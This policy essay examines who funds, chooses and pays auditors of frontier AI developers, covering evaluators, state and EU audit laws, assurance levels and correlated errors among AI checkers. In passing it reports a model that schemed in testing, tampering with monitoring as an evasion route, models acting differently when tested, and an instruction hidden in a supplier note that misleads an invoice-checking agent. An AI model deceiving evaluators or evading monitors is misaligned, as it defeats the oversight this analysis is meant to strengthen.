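Outside checks of AI developers are still mostly evaluations of their models. Charities and governments pay for much of this testing, so many evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, unlike Andersen and EY, which were paid by the companies they audited. They still need the developer's cooperation, because it can usually decide who sees a model before release, for how long and on what terms. New laws will add audits of the companies themselves. Under most of these laws, the developer will choose and pay its auditor.

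### Who tests the models, and who pays

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and studies whether they could do serious damage. It relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and free computing credits.

Some of METR's work comes close to an audit. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of whether one of Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and published its opinion of the reasoning. In August of that year it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI gave it confidential information about how the model had been trained. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report, a condition that applied to none of METR's other published reports. A developer has good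 reason to check a report for secrets, but the right to approve the whole text gives it more power than it needs to do that.

An unpaid evaluator also has a form of client rent, meaning a benefit it would lose if the developer dropped it. If a developer stops sharing unreleased models, the evaluator can no longer do the work that makes it useful to donors and governments. The pressure to please the developer is probably weaker than it is for a firm with millions in fees at stake, but the evaluator usually has no legal right to regain access.

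Apollo Research, a London group that started with philanthropic funding, tests whether models deceive the people who use or train them. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic acted on the advice by training the model further before releasing it. It also published the advice, though it could have kept it private.

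The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. Developers have voluntary agreements with it that let it test models before release. It isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI now has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before and after public release. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, but the government renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. Government evaluators answer to politicians rather than clients, and politicians can change what the evaluators look for.

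Those who vet AI models can also keep their methods from the public. In August 2026 the White House went over its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. Stopping developers from training models to pass particular tests may be a valid security reason to hide those tests, but it can't explain this decision, because the developers get to see the framework.

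Commercial assessors, like financial auditors, are typically hired by the companies they review. Schellman and A-LIGN, two American firms best known for checking companies' data security, also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it. The certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but the assessor does not have to test whether a particular model is dangerous. Both firms have a commercial interest in how governments write audit rules, because almost any requirement for outside audits would bring them business, and a requirement for accredited assessors would bring them more.

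### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch hadn't known either fact. When one contributor's complaint spread online in January 2025, many people asked whether the score meant anything.

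Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had kept to that agreement, had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and had looked at the results only after picking the version to announce.

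Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the two tests did not use exactly the same problems. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest.

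Hard tests need funding, and a sponsor who wants a hard test may get an honest one. Keeping OpenAI's role secret did more damage than its funding did. People who read about the 25% score could not take that role into account, much as buyers of mortgage bonds could not tell how many rating agencies the bank had asked for a rating.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

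All three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI may be right that the employees mishandled secrets, since a company can reasonably let employees talk to an evaluator while restricting what they hand over. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether that is what happened. Even if OpenAI was justified, the case matters to auditors because an outsider who wants to know how a developer makes decisions needs its staff to talk freely. Staff are less likely to do so if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired.

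### Who chooses and who pays under the new rules

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require audits of AI developers. California followed with two laws about the auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of them, and SB 813 lets the state designate some as independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In the White House accord, six American companies promised to hire auditors without any law requiring it.

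| | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Which conflicts are barred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | A financial interest of either party in the other; a fee that depends on the result |
| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Left open, so normally the company that wants the audit | Left open; the company may pay a reasonable fee | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; assigning people who worked on the subject for the client in the past 12 months |
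| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Whoever wants an assessment, which is voluntary | The company may pay, at market rates | A fee that depends on the result; further independence criteria to follow |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force) | The platform | The platform | Related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit; more than ten years in a row as auditor; a fee that depends on the result |
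| White House accord (auditor hired by 31 December 2026) | The developer | Presumably the developer | None in the published deadlines |

Under all five, the company can choose its own auditor. The three that regulate fees ban basing an auditor's pay on its findings, but an auditor can still lose the client over a harsh report, and neither Andersen nor EY needed a bonus to give a clean opinion.

### What Illinois requires

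The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

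The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

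The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. But the developer largely decides what to promise on each, somewhat as if a company wrote the accounting rules for its own audit. An auditor could therefore truthfully find that a developer with a weak framework had complied with it.

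The auditor still has some room to be critical. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. If it finds material departures from the requirements, it must explain them and recommend improvements. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who finds that a published safety claim contradicts the internal evidence should report it.

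Under the act's independence rules, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not require rotation or a cooling-off period, and it does not explicitly ban non-audit services. The auditor could not legally own shares in the developer. But the act does not define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether the auditor could sell the developer advice on writing its framework and then audit that framework, as Andersen did with the Raptors. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may bring in some of the accounting profession's own independence rules. It must also disclose in its report which conflicts of interest its staff have and how it manages conflicts.

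The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But developers may make auditors read documents on company premises and restrict them from taking notes or keeping copies. The theft of a frontier model's secrets could be very harmful, so some limits make sense, but they also mean that an auditor may have few records of its own. Investigators could reconstruct what Andersen knew about Enron largely because Andersen had its own notes and e-mails, even though it had shredded documents.

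The act gives the auditor a right of access to materials but no right to interview staff. Its whistleblower rules protect safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but they don't cover reports to the outside auditor. Other laws may protect an employee who tells the auditor more than the employer wanted.

If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

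### Can Illinois officials read the full audit report?

Law firms have described this part of the act differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. Cooley lists publishing a redacted version and providing "the audit report" to state officials as separate duties, which suggests that officials get the unredacted report.

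The text supports DLA Piper's reading. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send "a copy of the redacted report" to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A second clause lets those officials ask for access, but it too refers to the report "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it has removed as far as those concerns permit.

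Illinois's public-records exemption for unredacted audit reports does not give officials a right to demand those reports. The General Assembly exempted any unredacted report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to have some. A developer might hand over the full report voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so there should at least be a report to obtain.

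The redacted copy may leave out the details that would show whether the auditor did careful work. If officials see only this public version, they will have to judge the auditor mostly by its conclusions.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Together they set conditions for people who want to sell AI audits, in the expectation that later laws will create the demand. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

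AB 1405 is the stricter of the two. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, apparently meaning California's. Registered auditors must describe their methods, keep the evidence behind their findings for at least ten years and tell the client about any important gaps in their access. The client receives the report, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

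Its conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client, which would rule out a conflict like the one over Enron's Raptors. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months.

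Lawmakers were less strict about auditors going to work for the developers they audit. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing its audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can ask for one as soon as they finish. One argument for the weaker rule is that few people understand the safety of frontier models, and a strict ban might deter some of them from becoming auditors. But an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same reason to go easy on the developer as one who is already negotiating.

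Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This makes it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market. They have long handled confidential records and have detailed rules about conflicts of interest, though Andersen and EY had both too.

The agency may investigate other auditors when it receives a complaint, and it can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem. CalMatters' copy of the law also includes protection for employees who report their own audit firm to the state. It contains no schedule of routine inspections, although the agency can add professional standards by regulation.

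### A voluntary badge for assessors

SB 813 is voluntary for both IVOs and the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates". This requirement could limit bribery by overpayment, but market rates will be hard to establish with so few sales to compare. IVOs must also report each year any funding changes that affect their independence.

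According to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill gave developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage if an approved body had certified the model. Lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut, then dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

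That change was important because a company will pay for a certificate that protects it from lawsuits even if nobody believes the certificate, just as banks valued a AAA rating for the regulatory privileges that came with it. The final version gives developers less reason to shop for a generous assessor, but also less reason to hire one at all.

Descriptions of SB 813 may not match its final text. For example, the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes a new state commission on AI standards, which is not in the final text on the same page.

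OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three state laws, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would prefer a federal requirement with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was creating rules for auditors before the standards they would apply were ready. Developers might support the laws because the rules are too weak to trouble them, or equally because careful developers want a credible way to prove their care, as honest companies use financial audits to prove their honesty.

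Virginia and Connecticut are still studying audits and independent verification through working groups and pilot programs, MLex reports. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's legislature asked its technology commission to recommend a way to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California laws, argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Andersen. But EY survived the Wirecard fraud.

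### The European precedent

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) mainly covers online platforms rather than AI models, but its audit rules are already in use. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit at least once a year to check how well they meet their legal duties. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks their services create for society, such as risks to children or elections.

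Article 37 deals with two of the problems in the earlier cases. An audit organization cannot audit a platform if it has sold that platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for the 12 months after the audit. It also cannot audit the same platform under the act for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

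The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it won't. This is more useful than a simple pass or fail because the platform has to justify rejecting the advice.

A platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but it must then give its national regulator and the European Commission the complete version, with its reasons for the cuts. Illinois could have solved its redaction problem the same way.

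### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Later accounts name xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the sixth signatory.

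The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

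The pledges to hire an auditor within weeks are voluntary, and they set no deadline for finishing the audit. If hiring only means signing a contract, they are easy to meet. They also don't specify what the auditor should check, which auditors are too closely connected to the company, or who gets to read the result. A company could keep its promise on time by hiring a firm that already sells it advice.

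The auditor arrives a month before the company's minimum standards are due, so the company might ask the auditor to help write them. If the same firm later checked whether those standards were adequate, it would be reviewing its own work, which California will forbid registered auditors to do in audits covered by AB 1405.

One advantage of the accord over the state laws is speed. Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, and California's register need not open until 2029. Each of the six companies can decide whether to let its auditors start early in 2027 and publish what they find. If the companies do, later rules could build on that experience.

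### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

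Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a requirement for outside audits. MLex reported that the July version would have overridden state laws that imposed new duties on developers concerning audits, risk disclosure or incident reports, so it might have displaced the Illinois audit rule. The revised version would leave stronger state laws alone, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), describes catastrophic risk in much the same words as the Illinois law, which would make it easier for one audit to satisfy both. Illinois also allows a developer to follow a federal law in place of the state's if Illinois officials find that the federal rules, including those on audits, are at least substantially equivalent.

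A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would still have large developers hire their own auditors, but only from among IVOs that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper.

The other two major proposals rely more on government evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that disliked a government evaluator's findings could complain to the evaluator's superiors or to Congress, but unlike an audit client, it could not switch to another evaluator.

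## How does auditing an AI model differ from auditing accounts?

Financial auditors mostly check what a company has already reported. AI auditors do some of this too, such as checking whether a developer ran the safety tests it described. But many of their most important questions are about the future, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which makes an AI audit more like a credit rating.

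### A handful of clients

Arthur Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients. Only six companies agreed to the White House deadlines that Stan reported, so an auditor that worked only for those six would get, on average, a sixth of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues note that independence rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If the six clients paid equal fees, each would exceed both limits.

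Such an auditor would also lose less in a scandal, because it has only five other clients. A large consulting or accounting firm could stay under the limits, because AI developers would supply a small part of its income. Anthropic already works with one such firm, the consultancy Accenture. But at a large firm, the team in charge of the AI work would still depend on a few developers, much as Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron.

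Auditors also have some power when few organisations can credibly audit a frontier model, because a developer that drops one after a harsh report will struggle to replace it quietly.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

A listed company must have an audit, and it will not get a clean opinion if it denies its auditor access. An American AI developer that denies an auditor access currently faces little consequence beyond going without the audit, at least until the Illinois law takes effect in 2028. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers withholding details from invited evaluators and giving them very little time,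 and concludes that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic began doing this for METR in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the promise. Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The embarrassment of breaking a public promise offers some protection, but less than a legal right would.

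Auditors can penalise a developer for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as accounting standards already allow. Kalkar and colleagues would let an auditor report that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer could not get a better result by withholding evidence.

### Findings without a settled standard

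Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no agreed standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Andersen's critics could point to the 3% rule when they said that Chewco failed the test for independence, but an AI auditor who thinks a safeguard is too weak often has only professional judgement to offer, and the developer can find another expert who disagrees.

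METR and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two disagreed partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version of the report made this claim less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A numerical threshold can't settle much of a dispute like this unless the company and the auditor have agreed how to measure the number.

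Strict standards also have a drawback. In *Observable but not verifiable*, Arruñada (2026) distinguishes what an auditor can see from what it can prove to an outsider. A bank's auditor may notice that loan officers are becoming careless long before any borrower defaults. If courts and inspectors give credit only for provable findings, auditors learn to leave the others out. An AI auditor might notice that staff no longer take safety reviews seriously, which no checklist would capture. For now, though, the lack of standards to judge findings against is probably a bigger problem for AI auditors.

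### Auditors who know the people they check

Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They warn that people who share friends and ideas about AI risk may also overlook the same things. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

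Financial auditors also befriend their clients and go to work for them. But AI auditing has fewer experts to choose from, and many of them own shares in a developer. If the developer is private, former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

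Keeping auditors at a distance would make their work harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. But he fears that auditors who work alongside a developer's staff will become their friends and find it harder to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this way of working "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

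### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's access limits how confident it can be in its findings, so each of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose (AAL-1 to AAL-4) requires deeper access than the one before.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models; abilities that take skill to draw out |
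| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training records; records of computing use and safety decisions; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The full inner workings of every model; training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
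| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything the auditor cannot test. EY treated Wirecard's documents in roughly the same way, although it was supposed to provide much higher assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

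In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year. They also thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The first auditors hired under the White House accord will therefore be better able to detect carelessness than deliberate deception by developers.

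An auditor with access to one model may also learn little about the company. A developer has many versions at once, including some that only its own staff or particular customers use. An auditor can correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected and miss a riskier model that the public can't use.

### Evidence that outsiders never see

A financial auditor's working papers are private, but the accounts are public. Journalists could call Wirecard's supposed customers, and economists could compare thousands of credit ratings with later defaults. Outsiders can check much less of an AI audit if the developer has removed the evidence.

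An AI auditor may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions, as happened when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

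This is much better than an undisclosed cut, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still can't tell whether METR weighed the evidence well, and METR acknowledged that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Some secrecy is legitimate, since details of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer and to the body that oversees auditors, while the public gets a statement of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and what it could not assess. At least one outside body could then check the auditor's reasoning.

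### Grading an auditor's independence

Accountants' codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, instead propose grades from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They designed the scales for audits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and for audits done by such agents.

For **control**, a system or team that reviews itself scores 0, a second team in the same organisation scores 1, and an outside firm paid by the audited company scores 2. A score of 3 requires that a third party, such as a regulator, appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

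An auditor scores 0 for technology if it uses the same AI model and tools as the system it audits, and 2 if it uses a different model family, supplier and tools. A score of 3 requires that the auditor and the system share no AI components, or that the auditor use fixed checks that anyone can repeat without the company's help.

The evidence score is 0 for the system's own account of what it did, 1 for ordinary logs that its provider could alter, 2 for records that nobody can change afterwards without being noticed, and 3 for records that the provider could not have faked in the first place.

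The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the system's reports about itself. EY would have scored 2 for control at Wirecard, but little or nothing for the evidence it accepted about the money in Singapore. Under the Illinois law, no auditor could score above 2, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

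Taking the lowest grade makes sense only if a 2 on one scale is about as good as a 2 on another, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is an assumption. The control scale is also hard to apply to METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic for evaluations but depends on Anthropic for access. Still, the scales separate problems that are easy to confuse, and most independence rules in finance address only control.

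### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Technology should have its own scale because auditors increasingly use AI to check AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to read. If that model shares the audited model's weaknesses, it may miss the audited model's faults.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss a given fault is

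p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If the correlation is 0.5, they both miss

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

or 5.5%. The second checker then misses 55% of the faults that got past the first. Underestimating the correlation would repeat the mistake that made CDOs look safe.

Adding more checkers of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose 5.3% of faults are invisible to any checker built on a certain model, and each such checker independently misses 5% of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10% of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A hundred of them together would still miss the 5.3%. But one of them paired with a poor checker that misses half of all faults, for unrelated reasons, would miss only 5%. Real checkers might do better than the hundred do here, because 5.3% is the largest invisible share that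 fits a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5.

The assumed correlation is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. Neither paper tested audits, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

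Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how shared technology might affect an audit of an AI agent that checks invoices. In one case, someone hides an instruction in a supplier's note, and the agent fails to raise an alarm. An outside firm using the agent's own model family would catch and report the failure 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the company's internal team using unrelated technology. These figures rest on assumed inputs, so they don't prove that internal teams are better, but they suggest that hiring an outsider achieves little if the outsider's tools fail in the same cases as the agent.

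Using different technology won't make errors fully independent either, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### Two possible advantages

An accountant cannot go back and recount last year's stock, but an AI auditor can repeat another auditor's test with the same settings if the developer has stored that exact version of the model. If the first auditor reported that the model had failed a dangerous task and the second sees it succeed, the mistake can come to light before anyone is hurt.

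A second auditor can repeat a test of an AI model only if the first recorded its methods in enough detail. The result applies only to the model version and settings tested, and a developer may change a filter or add a tool within days. If the test was badly designed, the repeat will have the same flaws, and models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. Nobody can rerun an interview or a board's decision.

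The other possible advantage is that many evaluators are nonprofits that exist to make AI safer. One of them, METR, has been willing to criticise a developer in public. In May 2026 it found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and framing of a survey it relied on (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, which is evidence against the idea that developers always punish critics. But this example involves only one evaluator and one developer, and the public may never learn of criticism that an evaluator decided to leave out.

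A safety mission can also make staff reluctant to risk their access if they believe they do more good inside a developer than outside. Others may be too ready to see danger because their organisation exists to find it.

### Can reputation discipline an AI auditor?

Reputation works only if people can eventually tell good auditors from bad ones. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year after a careful audit, and a 1-in-200 chance after a careless one. If an auditor checks six developers for ten years, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 94% if the auditor is careful and 74% if it is careless. Someone who began by thinking the auditor was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that it was careful at only 56%.

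Careless auditing becomes apparent much faster at a large accounting firm than at an AI auditor. If 0.2% of a careful firm's clients and 1% of a careless firm's clients had a visible failure each year, then with 2,300 clients each, the careful firm would have about five failures in the first year and the careless firm would have 23.

Delay further weakens reputation as a check on auditors. By the time a model causes harm, the people who approved it may have changed jobs, perhaps to work for the developer. If the evidence is still confidential, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the auditor was negligent or unlucky. When failures are rare and hard to trace, displeasing the client is a more immediate threat to the auditor than a damaged reputation.

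A bad AI audit can sometimes be exposed without a disaster, though. If an auditor reports that a model's safeguards are strong and users break them in the first weekend, the auditor's reputation suffers at once. Reputation can therefore discipline an auditor on claims that outsiders can test soon after a model's release. This discipline is much weaker for claims about unreleased models, security against theft or a developer's internal decisions, where the auditor's report may be the only evidence the public ever gets.

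## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence comes from factories in India. In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat let four economists change how some plants got their environmental auditors, while other plants kept the existing system. Financial regulators have mostly tried milder rules, which still let clients choose and pay their auditors but limit the other services they can buy from them.

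### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

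Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would often have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. They also picked each of these plants' auditors at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

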